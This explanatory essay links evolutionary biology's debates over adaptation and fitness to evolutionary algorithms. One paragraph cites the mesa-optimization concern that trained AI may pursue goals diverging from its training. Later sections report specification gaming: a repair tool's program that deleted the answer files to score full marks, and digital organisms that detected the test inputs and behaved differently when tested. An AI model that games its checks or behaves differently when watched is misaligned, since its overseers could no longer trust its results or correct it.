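In 1979 Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin attacked the habit of explaining traits as optimal, in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*. Spandrels are the roughly triangular spaces that form as a by-product when a dome rests on rounded arches. The mosaics in the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice fit so well that a visitor might think the architect had made the spaces for them. Gould and Lewontin argued that biologists make the same mistake when they divide an organism into traits and invent a use for each. In their account, biologists invent another use when the evidence refutes the first, and blame a trade-off with some other trait when a trait seems less than optimal. They seldom consider that a trait might result from drift, the way bodies grow, or a side effect of selection on something else.

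One of Gould and Lewontin's examples is a study of bluebirds. The researcher put a stuffed male near two nests once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards, and the resident males attacked it less each time. He concluded that males guard against rivals only while a rival could still father the young. Gould and Lewontin thought it at least as likely that the males had worked out that the bird was stuffed. Showing the stuffed bird to other males for the first time after laying would have distinguished the two explanations.

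Geoffrey Parker and John Maynard Smith replied in *Optimality theory in evolutionary biology* (*Nature*, 1990). They argued that an optimality model assumes, rather than tests, that organisms are optimal. It uses that assumption to test more specific ideas, such as which options are open to the animal, what limits it, and what it gains from each choice. For example, a male dung fly that mates for longer fertilizes more of a female's eggs, but with diminishing returns, and it loses time in which it could look for another female. Parker used measurements of both effects to calculate a best mating time of 41 minutes, while the flies took about 36. On this view, the five-minute gap is a reason to look for a disadvantage the model left out or a wrong estimate.

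Gould and Lewontin could respond that this is exactly their complaint, since researchers keep the assumption of optimality whatever the flies do. Revising the model answers that objection only if researchers can test the revised model on data that did not suggest the revision. The wasp experiments meet this standard better than most. The theory predicted a number for each situation from the number of mothers and the size of their broods, and the prediction for a later-arriving female could easily have been wrong.

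Success of this kind in some species doesn't show how often selection gets close to an optimum. Birch doubts that nature is full of near-optimal organisms, but he separates that claim from the decision to study adaptation. Levin and Grafen are more confident, but they concede that field studies use inclusive-fitness maximization as a working hypothesis and usually can't test it, because a test would require genetic information that hardly anyone has.

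Comparisons among similar species can show where the approximation is good. Females of many fig wasp species crawl into a fig, lay their eggs and die there, so a researcher who opens the fig can count the mothers as well as their sons and daughters. In the 1980s Allen Herre did this for several species in Panama. The wasps came closest to the predicted sex ratios in the situations their species met most often. Those whose ancestors had nearly always laid alone adjusted their sex ratios poorly when they had to share a fig.

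## What organisms pursue, and what selection tracked

A fig wasp dies before her offspring mature, so she can't learn from the outcome whether she laid the right proportion of sons. Whatever guides her egg-laying must rely on what she can sense at the time.

In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), the evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides take a similar view of all organisms, including people, calling them "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers". An adaptation is an inherited feature that spread because it helped earlier carriers or their relatives to reproduce. Organisms carry out their adaptations in whatever surroundings they are in. This tends to raise their fitness while those surroundings resemble the ones in which the adaptations evolved, but an organism need not have any way to check whether its fitness is being raised.

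### From selection to behaviour

*From Evolution to Behavior* (Cosmides and Tooby, 1987) uses the example of a newly hatched herring gull, which pecks at a red dot on its parent's beak. The pecking makes the parent bring up food. Chicks that pecked at the dot presumably got more food and left more descendants than chicks that didn't, so the response spread. That comparison took many generations and many chicks, while a chick alive today only sees a red dot and pecks.

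Many adaptations are more flexible than this. People inherit hunger and work out how to satisfy it with whatever is around. They don't inherit instructions for opening a fridge and eating a slice of cheese, as Astral Codex Ten's *Willpower, Human and Machine* points out. Hunger gives them a goal in the ordinary sense, since they plan how to get food and change the plan when it fails. Tooby and Cosmides accept that some adaptations work through goals, such as staying warm or protecting an infant, but deny that any adaptation has maximum fitness as its goal.

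This changes which questions about behaviour are worth asking. If Susan salts her eggs, Tooby and Cosmides would ask what mechanism makes people like salt, rather than how the salt increases her fitness. They would also ask how that mechanism suited humans when they lived as hunter-gatherers, given how much salt their bodies needed and how easily they could find it.

*Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), applies the same reasoning to sugar. We like sugar because a long line of our ancestors liked it, ate fruit and had children. We inherited a sensor on the tongue, connected to brain circuits that make us want more of what we have just eaten. Today that taste may lead to obesity and fewer children, the opposite of the effect that made it spread. Yudkowsky adds that someone who deliberately maximized their genetic fitness would never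 eat a cookie unless they were starving. That is an exaggeration, because one cookie has almost no effect on how many children a person has, though a lifetime of overeating could affect the number.

The labels "adaptation-executer" and "fitness-maximizer" are not mutually exclusive by definition. A chess program searches for strong positions by executing instructions. An animal could likewise have an adaptation for estimating its own fitness and acting on the estimate. Tooby and Cosmides therefore need to explain why evolution has not produced such an adaptation.

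### Why fitness is a poor guide to action

Cosmides and Tooby look for that reason by imagining a person whose only rule is to choose whatever will leave them with more grandchildren. This person has to decide whether to eat fruit or feces, but can't live two lives that differ only in diet and compare the results. They may die of an infection if they try feces, and if they eat only fruit, they never learn whether feces would have been better. They also can't count their grandchildren until decades after the meal.

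Watching other people is of limited help, because their lives differ in many ways besides diet. Suppose a habit raises the average number of surviving children by 1 per cent, from 2 to 2.02, and family sizes vary by chance about as much as in a simple random model. An observer would have to follow about 40,000 people with the habit and 40,000 without it to the end of their reproductive lives to distinguish the difference clearly from chance. Selection can act on a difference this small even in a population of 500, but it takes hundreds of generations, and therefore hundreds of thousands of lives.

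The rule also doesn't help a person decide which actions to consider. A person facing a tiger could run, hide, sing or do a cartwheel, and has no time to estimate how many grandchildren would follow from each. The person can't learn one general lesson about relatives either. Fitness usually increases when people avoid close relatives as mates, favour them when giving help, and keep away from them when one has a contagious disease.

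A dislike of foul smells avoids most of these problems because it works immediately, takes little effort, and depends on something the person can detect. Cosmides and Tooby conclude that natural selection must have produced many specialized mental programs, each with its own cues and criteria for what counts as an error.

Cosmides and Tooby's argument is strong against the idea that an animal could discover from scratch what is good for its fitness. It is weaker support for the idea that the mind has a separate program for each kind of problem, because a general ability to learn, combined with a few inherited likes and dislikes, could also teach an animal to eat fruit and avoid feces. They would count even an inherited dislike of a smell as specialized knowledge, but saying that animals inherit such knowledge is a much smaller claim than saying that the mind is made up largely of specialized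 programs.

### When the cue and the outcome come apart

An inherited response to a cue can become harmful if the environment changes faster than the response can evolve. In what biologists call an evolutionary trap, an organism prefers an option that now lowers its fitness because it still follows cues that once indicated a good one.

In September 1981 two entomologists, Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz, came across such a trap near Dongara in Western Australia. Crew describes in *Australia's beer-loving jewel beetle* how male jewel beetles of the genus *Julodimorpha* were flying a metre or two above the ground in search of females, which are large and cannot fly. Some of the males were trying to mate with discarded beer bottles, the short brown kind that Australians call stubbies.

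Gwynne and Rentz then put four stubby beer bottles on open ground where passing males could see them. KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013) quotes their results. Within 30 minutes two bottles had attracted beetles, and six males mounted bottles in all. None left until the researchers removed it. One male stayed on a bottle while ants bit his genitals.

*Beetles on the Bottle* (Gwynne and Rentz, 1983) suggests that the males responded to the colour of the glass and to its small bumps, which reflected light much as a female's pitted back does. The test used four bottles of the same kind, so it cannot show which cue mattered more. It also involved only six males, too few to tell how many matings the population lost to the bottles, but it does show how easily the mistake occurs.

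Before there were bottles, responding to such a simple cue may still have been the best available strategy. Suppose each male has time to court just one female. A male that courts on sight always succeeds, while a male that first inspects her closely loses one female in ten to a faster rival. Without bottles, the hasty males leave more offspring. If a bottle holds a hasty male for the rest of his life, haste becomes the worse strategy once bottles make up more than a tenth of the objects males come across. Selection would then favour closer inspection, provided some beetles carry alleles for it.

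A trap can also form because selection has worked well. In *Nature* in 2018, Michael Singer and Camille Parmesan described an isolated population of Edith's checkerspot butterflies in a Nevada meadow. Cattle ranching had brought in a European plantain, and caterpillars survived better on it than on the native plant where females had always laid their eggs. The females evolved a preference for plantain, until the whole population depended on it. In 2005 the ranchers removed their cattle. Grass grew around the plantain and cooled the caterpillars, which need warmth. The population died out, and nobody saw any of the butterflies there from 2008 to 2012.

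The native plant grew in drier places where removing the cattle made no difference. Females that still laid eggs on it could have saved the population, but selection had already eliminated them. In each generation the preference for plantain had been associated with higher fitness, and the ranchers' later decision could not affect which butterflies had already left more offspring. In 2013 and 2014 new butterflies settled in the meadow and used only the native plant.

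### The dispute over contraception

People who use contraception are the most discussed case of organisms that do not pursue fitness. In a 2022 essay, *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that human motives diverged from genetic fitness only some time after the invention of farming, when a lot of new technology, including contraception, arrived much faster than selection could respond, people began to reflect more on themselves, and culture shaped them more strongly.

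Kaj Sotala disputes this in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*. The essay also questions whether evolution optimizes fitness at all. Sotala argues that people have always been able to limit the size of their families, because a newborn dies without care. Citing the book *The Anthropology of Childhood*, he reports that the Aché, foragers in Paraguay, killed about a fifth of their children. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of the 141 births in one study ended in infanticide. Foragers have to carry small children from camp to camp and keep feeding them until they are well into their teens. Farmers, who can put children to work early, have larger families.

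Sotala concludes that evolution gave people several motives, including desires to have sex, to have children and to look after children, and ways to weigh these against other aims. Modern conditions have changed the weights, but the motives are the same. He cites a 2022 survey in which 22 per cent of respondents neither had nor wanted children, so 78 per cent had or wanted them.

The infanticide figures do not show that foragers valued other things more than reproduction, because limiting births can raise fitness. Suppose that 30 per cent of babies survive when births are two years apart, and 80 per cent survive when births are four years apart. A mother who has ten babies at the shorter interval raises three children, while a mother who has five at the longer interval raises four. A parent who abandons a newborn to keep an older child alive may likewise end up with more descendants. One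 person who replied to Sotala also suspects that he chose extreme examples, and the Ayoreo figure does come from a society where women commonly had several short affairs before settling down.

Another commenter, apparently the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, replied that infanticide is a very poor substitute for contraception because the mother has already gone through a dangerous and exhausting pregnancy. A third commenter thought this overstated the danger and cited a German midwife who recorded one maternal death in 350 births. Even at that rate, a woman with seven pregnancies would have a 2 per cent chance of dying from one of them, and each pregnancy would also take food and months of her time. Sotala answered that he had never meant to call the two methods equivalent. Others pointed out that forager populations replaced themselves, while many rich countries now have too few births to do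 so.

Gwern's main argument concerns sperm donation. *Ethical sperm donation*, an essay on his website, quotes a report that the average donor at Cryos, a large Danish sperm bank, can assume he has fathered 25 children. One donor in another registry apparently had more than 200. According to a commenter, a man can also send sperm privately for about $125 a time, with roughly a 10% chance of pregnancy per cycle. That comes to about $1,250 per pregnancy, and the recipient often pays for the shipping. A man who knew this and wanted to maximize his fitness would donate as often as he could, but hardly any men do.

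Sotala replied that there were no sperm banks when human motives evolved, so selection never favoured donating to them. This explains why most men do not donate, but it also implies that men act on older motives and do not pursue fitness itself. Demand for donated sperm is limited, so most men could not have 25 children this way even if they all tried. But the example does answer part of the argument that fitness is too hard to calculate. Anyone who knows some biology can easily work out that donating raises one's fitness, and most men still have no wish to do it.

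One commenter called humans the greatest success in the history of life because their numbers have grown so fast. On this view, the children that modern people choose not to have are a tiny loss compared with the gains from human brains. The growth is evidence that human motives led to many surviving children in the past, but not that anyone was aiming at fitness or that the motives will keep having this effect.

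Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson (2012) tested whether having fewer children could still lead to more descendants in the long run, because well-educated and wealthy children might have more children themselves. They followed the descendants of about 14,000 people born in Uppsala, Sweden, between 1915 and 1929. People with fewer children had descendants who did better at school and earned more, but those descendants did not go on to have more children, so small families reduced the number of later descendants.

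This result partly supports both positions. Wanting one's children to do well is plausibly an old motive, and it still affects how many children people have, as Sotala says. But acting on it now leaves people with fewer descendants, as Yudkowsky says. In the comments, Sotala accepts a modest version of Yudkowsky's argument, that once a motive exists, it keeps operating even if its effect on fitness changes. He objects to the stronger claim that modern behaviour has lost all connection with what selection favoured. His main critic replies that the modest version is enough for the argument, because a broad motive such as curiosity or fear of death can lead to completely new actions when people gain new abilities.

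Both men were arguing about artificial intelligence, where writers use the human case to ask whether a trained system will pursue what its developers trained it for. The usual source is *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. They warn that training may produce a system that searches for ways to reach its own goal, which may match the training criterion only under training conditions, as human motives once matched fitness. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the comparison again in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a review of the book, the philosopher William MacAskill objected that nothing in evolution was trying to make creatures that would maximize fitness in unfamiliar environments, whereas developers will try to make systems that behave well in unfamiliar situations. His objection weakens the prediction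 that training will fail, but the human case still shows that a process can select for an outcome without producing a mind that wants it.

### Selection on people who have other plans

Allele frequencies follow reproductive success even if nobody in the population cares about it. Sean Byars and colleagues (2010) studied this in women from the Framingham Heart Study, which has recorded the health of families in a Massachusetts town since 1948. They compared women's traits with the number of children they had, and used family relationships to estimate how much of the variation in each trait was genetic. From this they predicted that after ten generations of selection alone, the women's female descendants would be about 2 centimetres shorter and 1 kilogram heavier, have their first child about five months earlier, and reach menopause about ten months later.

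That forecast assumes that the same traits will go with larger families for another two or three centuries. Augustine Kong and colleagues (2017) looked in Iceland for a change that had already happened. They gave each person a score based on many genetic variants associated with longer education. People with higher scores had fewer children and had them later. Among 129,808 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990, the average score fell by about 0.01 standard deviations per decade.

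Over the whole period this adds up to 0.08 standard deviations, so someone with an average score for 1990 would have ranked just below the middle in 1910. The change is small, and Icelanders still spent far more years at school than their grandparents. In a society where students could easily combine education with raising children, the same variants might have little effect on family size. But in Iceland the variants became rarer, even though that was not the aim of the people who put off having children to study.

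Selection may eventually act on the wish for children itself. Suppose that one person in ten has an inherited disposition to want a large family. Couples with the disposition have 3 children, and other couples have 1.5. For simplicity, assume that people choose partners of their own type, all children survive, and children always inherit their parents' disposition.

| Generation | Share with the disposition | Average children per couple | Population (starting at 100) |
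|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.65 | 100 |
| 1 | 18% | 1.77 | 83 |
| 2 | 31% | 1.96 | 73 |
| 3 | 47% | 2.21 | 72 |
| 4 | 64% | 2.46 | 79 |

The population shrinks for three generations while the disposition spreads, then grows again. This happens even if nobody wants the population to recover or knows that the disposition is inherited. Gwern similarly predicts that if sperm banks lasted for enough millennia, men would gradually be born with an urge to use them.

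Real populations would respond much more slowly than this one. Children often want smaller or larger families than their parents did, and many people choose partners who want a different number of children than they do. Housing costs, the length of education and the available contraception can all change within one generation, and each can change which inherited dispositions lead to more children.

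## How evolutionary algorithms copy natural selection, and what they change

An evolutionary algorithm is a computer search that keeps a collection of candidate solutions, varies them and retains the ones with better scores. The programmer sets the direction of selection, as an animal breeder does, and the objective is known because the programmer writes the scoring rule. Nobody sets the direction of selection in a town or a population of beetles, so comparing these programs with living populations helps to separate what selection does by itself from what a programmer has to add.

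### A genetic algorithm, step by step

John Holland invented the genetic algorithm at the University of Michigan in the 1970s. *Essentials of Metaheuristics* (Luke, 2009) describes the standard version. A small invented problem shows how it works. A courier's bicycle can carry 10 kilograms, and six parcels are waiting.

| Parcel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight (kg) | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
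| Fee | 9 | 5 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 7 |

The programmer first chooses an encoding. Here each candidate is a string of six bits, where a 1 means that the courier takes the parcel. The score is the sum of the fees, or zero if the load is too heavy. The program starts with random strings and scores them. With four candidates, the result might be:

| Candidate | Weight (kg) | Score | Chance of selection in each draw |
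|---|---|---|---|
| 101000 | 6 | 13 | 33% |
| 010011 | 7 | 15 | 38% |
| 000110 | 6 | 11 | 28% |
| 110100 | 12 | 0 | 0% |

The program then draws two parents, with chances proportional to their scores. Suppose it draws the top two. In crossover, it cuts both strings at the same random point and swaps the ends. A cut after the third bit gives the children 101011 and 010000. The first is the best possible load, which weighs exactly 10 kilograms and earns 23. The second earns only 5.

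The program then mutates the children, flipping each bit with a probability of one in six. A child has only a 33 per cent chance of staying unchanged, so the best load may be lost before the program has scored it. The program breeds another pair of children in the same way, replaces the four parents with the four children, and starts again. It also records the best candidate it has scored so far, and stops when that candidate is ideal or time runs out.

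Many programmers add elitism, copying one or more of the best candidates unchanged into the next generation. The best score in the population then cannot fall, but the average can, because crossover and mutation often make children worse than their parents.

With six parcels, the courier could check all 64 possible loads, but 60 parcels give more than a billion billion.

Crossover can only rearrange bits that are already in the population. If every string has a 0 in the sixth place, only a mutation can produce a string that loads parcel 6. Luke also points out that using crossover assumes the parts of a solution contribute to the score somewhat independently. The enzyme whose two parts had to match violates this assumption.

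### Evolution strategies

Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel developed a different method, the evolution strategy, in Berlin in the mid-1960s. Its candidates are usually lists of ordinary numbers, such as an oven temperature and a baking time. Mutation adds a small random amount to each number, typically drawn from a bell curve.

In a (5, 20) evolution strategy, the program scores 20 candidates, keeps the best five, makes four mutated copies of each and discards the parents. In a (5 + 20) strategy, the parents stay and compete with their children. Luke warns that a very good parent can then keep winning until the whole population descends from it and is stuck on one local peak. In the (5, 20) version, the best score can drop from one generation to the next, which makes it easier for the population to leave such a peak.

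The programmer also has to choose the size of the mutations. Rechenberg's one-fifth rule increases it when more than a fifth of the children are better than their parents, and reduces it when fewer are. As with Fisher's out-of-focus microscope, a high success rate is a sign that the changes are too small, and a low rate is a sign that they overshoot. Rechenberg based the rule on experiments with simple test problems, and Luke considers it only a starting point for harder ones.

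### Estimating a slope from scores

Some evolution strategies use the scores to estimate a gradient, which is the direction in which the score rises most steeply. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, start with a single list of settings, *θ*. The program makes *n* copies and adds random noise to each, *σ* times a number *ε* drawn from a bell curve for each setting. It gives each copy a score *F* and then moves the original settings to

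*θ*′ = *θ* + *α* × (1/(*nσ*)) × Σ *Fε*

where *α* controls the size of the step. Suppose there is one setting, now at 1, and the score is −(*θ* − 3)², so the best value is 3. The program doesn't know this formula and can only try values. With *σ* = 0.1, it tries 1.1 (*ε* = 1) and gets −3.61, then tries 0.9 (*ε* = −1) and gets −4.41. The estimated slope is (−3.61 + 4.41) / (2 × 0.1) = 4, which is the true slope at 1. With *α* = 0.1 the setting moves to 1.4, and the score rises from −4 to −2.56.

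When there are many settings, the algorithm changes all of them at once in each copy. It then raises a setting if the copies with a higher value for that setting tended to score well. The effects of the other settings act as noise, which averages out with enough copies.

This update closely resembles natural selection on a trait. The average of *Fε* is the covariance between the noise and the score, and in the Price equation the change due to selection is the covariance between a trait and relative fitness. If all scores are positive and *α* equals *σ*² divided by the average score, the settings move on average exactly as far as one generation of selection would move the mean of an inherited trait. But the program then discards all the copies and spreads new ones around the updated settings. A natural population descends from the survivors, so selection changes its variation as well as its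 mean.

The method raises the average score of all the copies, which Salimans and colleagues describe as a blurred version of the original objective. The search can therefore favor a broad peak over a higher but narrower one, as happened with the virus that had a high mutation rate. Blurring also makes the method usable when the score jumps, as in a game that a player either wins or loses. Such a game has no slope to calculate directly, but the average result still changes smoothly with the settings.

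Salimans and colleagues used this to train neural networks to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Computers working in parallel could reconstruct each other's random changes, so each only had to send the others its score, a single number. With 1,440 workers, the program trained a simulated human figure to walk in under ten minutes. On most Atari games it matched an established method, but needed three to ten times as much data.

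Salimans and colleagues argue that the method's performance depends more on the difficulty of the problem than on the number of settings, although one would expect a method that tries random directions to do badly with very many settings. In 2025, Xin Qiu and colleagues reported in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* that the method could tune language models with billions of settings, using only about 30 noisy copies per step. On an arithmetic puzzle, it did better than the standard reinforcement-learning methods they compared it with. This result is easier to explain if many different combinations of settings would have solved the puzzle.

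### How long it takes to turn 100 bits to 1

For very simple algorithms, mathematicians can calculate how long the search will take. The most studied is the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, which has one parent and one child. *Theoretical Analysis of Stochastic Search Algorithms* (Lehre and Oliveto, 2017) defines it as a program that copies a string of *n* bits, flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/*n*, and keeps the copy if its score is at least as high as the parent's.

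Each step flips one bit on average, but it can flip none or several. The owner of the machine with three switches got stuck at 100 because flipping any one switch lowered the output. The (1+1) algorithm can flip two or three switches at once. From 100 it reaches 111 with probability 2/27 and 011 with probability 1/27, so it leaves 100 after nine steps on average.

The standard test problem, OneMax, gives a string one point for each 1 it contains. Suppose that *k* zeros remain. The chance that one particular zero flips and nothing else does is

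(1/*n*) × (1 − 1/*n*)^(*n*−1)

The second factor is always at least 1/*e*, or about 0.37, so this chance is at least 1/(*en*). Any of the *k* zeros will do, and the chance of an improvement is therefore at least *k*/(*en*). An event with probability *q* takes 1/*q* attempts on average, which means that the next improvement takes at most *en*/*k* steps. In the worst case the search starts with *n* zeros and removes them one at a time. Adding up the waiting times gives

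*en* × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*)

The sum in brackets is the *n*th harmonic number, *H*ₙ. According to *Better Runtime Guarantees Via Stochastic Domination* (2018), the bound of *enH*ₙ was one of the first results in this field. For 100 bits, *H*ₙ is 5.187 and the bound is about 1,410 steps.

The last seven bits account for half of that time. When 50 zeros remain, the bound on the wait for the next improvement is between five and six steps, but when only one remains, the bound is 272 steps.

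The actual average is lower, because a random string already has about 50 ones and some steps gain more than one point. Hwang, Panholzer and colleagues (2014), in *Probabilistic analysis of the (1+1)-evolutionary algorithm*, worked it out almost exactly. *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018) gives the result as

*en* ln(*n*) − 1.8925*n* + (*e*/2) ln(*n*) + 0.5978

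plus terms that vanish as *n* grows. For 100 bits this is about 1,069 steps. Adding up waiting times can also show that the search cannot be much faster. In *Lower Bounds from Fitness Levels Made Easy* (2021), this argument gives a minimum of *en* ln(*n*) − 4.871*n*, minus a term that grows only like the logarithm of *n*. The upper and lower limits therefore have the same leading term.

There are about 10^30 strings of 100 bits, so guessing at random would take about that many attempts. The search is fast because each bit adds to the score regardless of the others. If strings with 99 ones scored zero, the search would have to jump from 98 ones directly to 100, without accepting the lower score. That jump would take about 27,000 attempts on average.

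A score can also lead the search away from the best string. Suppose each 0 earns a point, but the string with no zeros scores highest. The search soon reaches all zeros, and every bit must then flip at once to reach the best string. With ten bits, this takes ten billion steps on average, although there are only 1,024 strings. Hwang and colleagues cite problems of this kind to show that the algorithm can be far slower than checking every possibility. They also cite problems where adding crossover to a mutation-only search reduces the time needed from exponential to polynomial.

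### One framework for populations and programs

Population genetics and evolutionary computation developed almost separately, but *Toward a unifying framework for evolutionary processes* (Paixão, Badkobeh and colleagues, 2015) describes both with the same mathematics. It represents a population as a sequence of genotypes and each generation as a series of operators acting on that sequence.

A selection operator can copy or drop genotypes but cannot create new ones. A mutation operator acts on each individual separately and, if applied often enough, can turn any genotype into any other. A recombination operator shuffles alleles between individuals without changing the expected allele frequencies. Paixão and colleagues show that most of the common models in both fields meet these conditions.

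The (1+1) algorithm closely resembles an adaptive walk. Both keep a single genotype and try one mutant at a time. They differ only in how they select mutants. The algorithm always accepts a better mutant, whereas a new mutation with a 1 per cent advantage has about a 2 per cent chance of taking over a large population. If each bit in the 100-bit task raised fitness by 1 per cent, a population would need roughly 50 times as many mutants as the algorithm. In a small population, harmful mutants could also take over, making the walk more like simulated annealing.

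The simple genetic algorithm has nearly the same structure as the Wright–Fisher model with several loci. Both select in proportion to fitness, recombine and mutate. The genetic algorithm involves chance at every step, whereas the Wright–Fisher model calculates the expected genotype frequencies exactly and uses chance only to draw the next generation from them.

Other algorithms have no natural counterpart. The compact genetic algorithm stores only a probability for each bit. It draws two strings, compares their scores, and moves the probabilities by 1/*n* towards the winner wherever the strings differ. Paixão and colleagues found no model like this in population genetics. They also surveyed recent work and found that their framework could represent most population genetics models, but not a substantial share of the algorithms engineers write for particular problems.

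A common language helps because the two fields use some of the same words differently. For example, computer scientists also use "drift" to mean an algorithm's expected progress in one step, which is nearly the opposite of genetic drift. It can also expose algorithms that differ only in name. *Epigenetic opportunities for evolutionary computation* notes that it is hard to judge the originality of the hundreds of published methods inspired by nature, since some change the vocabulary but not the mathematics.

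### A score is not biological fitness

"Fitness" causes the most confusion. Programmers often use it for the score, while biologists use it for the expected number of offspring. The same scores can lead to very different offspring numbers under different selection methods. Suppose four candidates have scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the program selects four parents. Proportional selection works as in the courier example. In tournament selection, the program picks two candidates at random for each parent, possibly the same one twice, and takes the better. In truncation selection, it takes each of the best two twice.

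| Score | Expected copies, proportional | Expected copies, tournament | Expected copies, truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.75 | 2 |

If every score were 100 points higher, proportional selection would give every candidate between 0.98 and 1.02 copies, and selection would almost stop. The other two columns would not change, because tournaments and truncation depend only on the ranking. Luke gives this as a reason for preferring tournaments late in a run, when all the scores are high and close together.

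The table's last three columns correspond to biological fitness, but nothing in nature corresponds to the first. The load 101000 would earn the courier 13 even if the program never copied it, whereas a bird has no fitness apart from how it and others like it survive and reproduce. Biologists can measure wing length or feeding rate beforehand and use it to predict fitness, but the prediction may be wrong. A programmer's score can't be wrong in this way, because the program uses it to choose which candidates reproduce.

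Other differences follow from the programmer's control over the process:

| | Typical evolutionary algorithm | Population in nature |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction depends on | a score written in advance | how organisms fare in their surroundings |
| Variation | at rates the programmer chooses | at rates that can themselves evolve |
| Population size | constant | rises and falls, sometimes to zero |
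| Best individual | the program can keep it for ever | it dies, and in sexual species its genotype breaks up |
| End | a good enough score or a time limit | none, except extinction |

An algorithm with a constant population size cannot drive its population extinct. Even if all four loads score almost nothing, the program still fills four places in the next generation. In this respect it is like a model that assigns only relative fitness.

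Keeping the best individual forever, which is called elitism, is a larger change. Paixão and colleagues call this unrealistic in nature, where chance can remove any individual. Elitism also protects a good combination from being broken up by crossover. The courier's program can keep a copy of 101011 while breeding from it to test new combinations, which a sexual species cannot do with its fittest genotype.

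With a fixed, error-free score, the best score in an elitist program therefore never drops. If the program's mutations can reach every candidate, it will also eventually find the one with the highest score, as Lehre and Oliveto point out. But this may take ten billion steps for candidates of ten bits, and the one it finds may still not be what the programmer wanted.

### High scores that miss the intention

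*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects cases where an evolutionary program produced something its users had not expected. In one, Peter Krcah wanted to evolve simulated creatures that jump, so he scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced small creatures that jumped about 7 centimetres, but some produced tall, motionless towers whose centre of gravity was high from the start.

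Krcah then changed the score to the height reached by the block that started closest to the ground. The new winners had a heavy head on top of a long, thin pole. They kicked off slightly, fell head first and swung the foot of the pole into the air, scoring nearly ten times better than before without jumping. Both scores seemed reasonable because they rise when a creature jumps well, but they also rise in other ways that are easier to achieve.

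GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software, scores each altered program by how many tests it passes. Researchers gave it a sorting program that sometimes failed, along with tests that checked whether the output was in order. One of the resulting programs passed by always returning an empty list, which has no numbers out of order.

In another GenProg experiment, the score measured how closely a program's output matched the correct answers in a set of files. One program deleted the answer files, and the test gave full marks when it found nothing to compare. Many other broken programs then got perfect scores without having changed. Their scores had come to depend on what another program did, much as an organism's fitness depends on its neighbours.

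The people who reported these cases noticed the problem and could usually correct the score. Lehman and colleagues say that such mismatches are probably the most common way in which evolutionary programs surprise their users, but we can't tell from a collection of memorable stories how often they happen. The mismatches also have no exact parallel in nature, because nobody intended selection to produce any particular result, such as healthy mice, that a meiotic driver could defeat by spreading while harming its carriers.

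### Digital organisms that copy themselves

Some researchers leave out the score. In the early 1990s, the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer, and placed in its memory an 80-instruction program that copied itself. The system occasionally introduced errors into the programs, and when the memory filled up, it removed some programs, mostly old ones. Nothing in Tierra ranked the programs. A type became more common if its members made more copies of themselves before the system removed them.

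Parasitic programs only 45 instructions long soon appeared. Their short length made them quick to copy, but they could not copy themselves alone and had to run the copying instructions of longer programs nearby, their hosts. Some hosts then evolved resistance. Ray had not written a score for parasitism or resistance, and no fixed score for each program could have described the parasites' success, because it rose and fell with the number of hosts.

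Avida, a later system, also uses programs that copy themselves. Researchers can give extra processing time to programs that perform chosen calculations, which lets those programs copy themselves faster. Researchers choose what earns this reward, as a programmer does with a score, but the reward only helps programs reproduce, as food does for animals. A program that calculates perfectly but copies itself badly still dies out.

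Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria and colleagues (2003) used Avida to study how a complex ability evolves. They rewarded programs for performing nine logical operations, with larger rewards for harder ones. The hardest, which checks whether two inputs are equal bit by bit, evolved in 23 of 50 populations. In another 50 populations, they rewarded only this operation, and it evolved in none. The populations could adapt in both cases, but the operation evolved only where simpler operations on the way to it also helped programs reproduce.

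Self-copying programs may evolve ways around a rule that a researcher imposes on them. Lehman and colleagues report an experiment in which Ofria tried to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. After every mutation, he tested the mutant in isolation and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise.

The test had always used the same inputs, so programs had evolved that stopped copying when they received those inputs and copied quickly everywhere else. Ofria then varied the inputs, but programs evolved that performed the useful calculations only some of the time. One that performed a calculation half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could copy itself faster afterwards. Ofria succeeded by tracking copying rates in the main population and removing any program that copied itself faster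 than its ancestors had.

Copying with inherited errors and competition for limited space were thus enough to produce adaptation, parasites and resistance without an external score. Evolving a particular ability is harder, because the environment has to reward that ability and usually some of the steps towards it.

### Rewarding novelty

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley removed the goal from the score in another way. In novelty search, a candidate scores well if it behaves differently from the other candidates and from a stored selection of earlier ones. Suppose earlier robots in a corridor stopped after 1, 2 and 3 metres, and novelty is the average distance to the two nearest stopping points. A robot that stops at 10 metres scores 7.5, and one that stops at 2.5 metres scores 0.5. Once several robots have stopped near 10 metres, another that stops there no longer scores highly.

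In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Lehman and Stanley tested this with simulated robots in mazes. In the harder maze, heading straight for the goal led into dead ends. Only 3 of 40 runs produced a robot that solved this maze when robots were scored on closeness to the goal, compared with 39 of 40 when they were scored on the novelty of their final position. Rewarding closeness kept the search in the dead ends, which stopped being novel once enough robots had been there.

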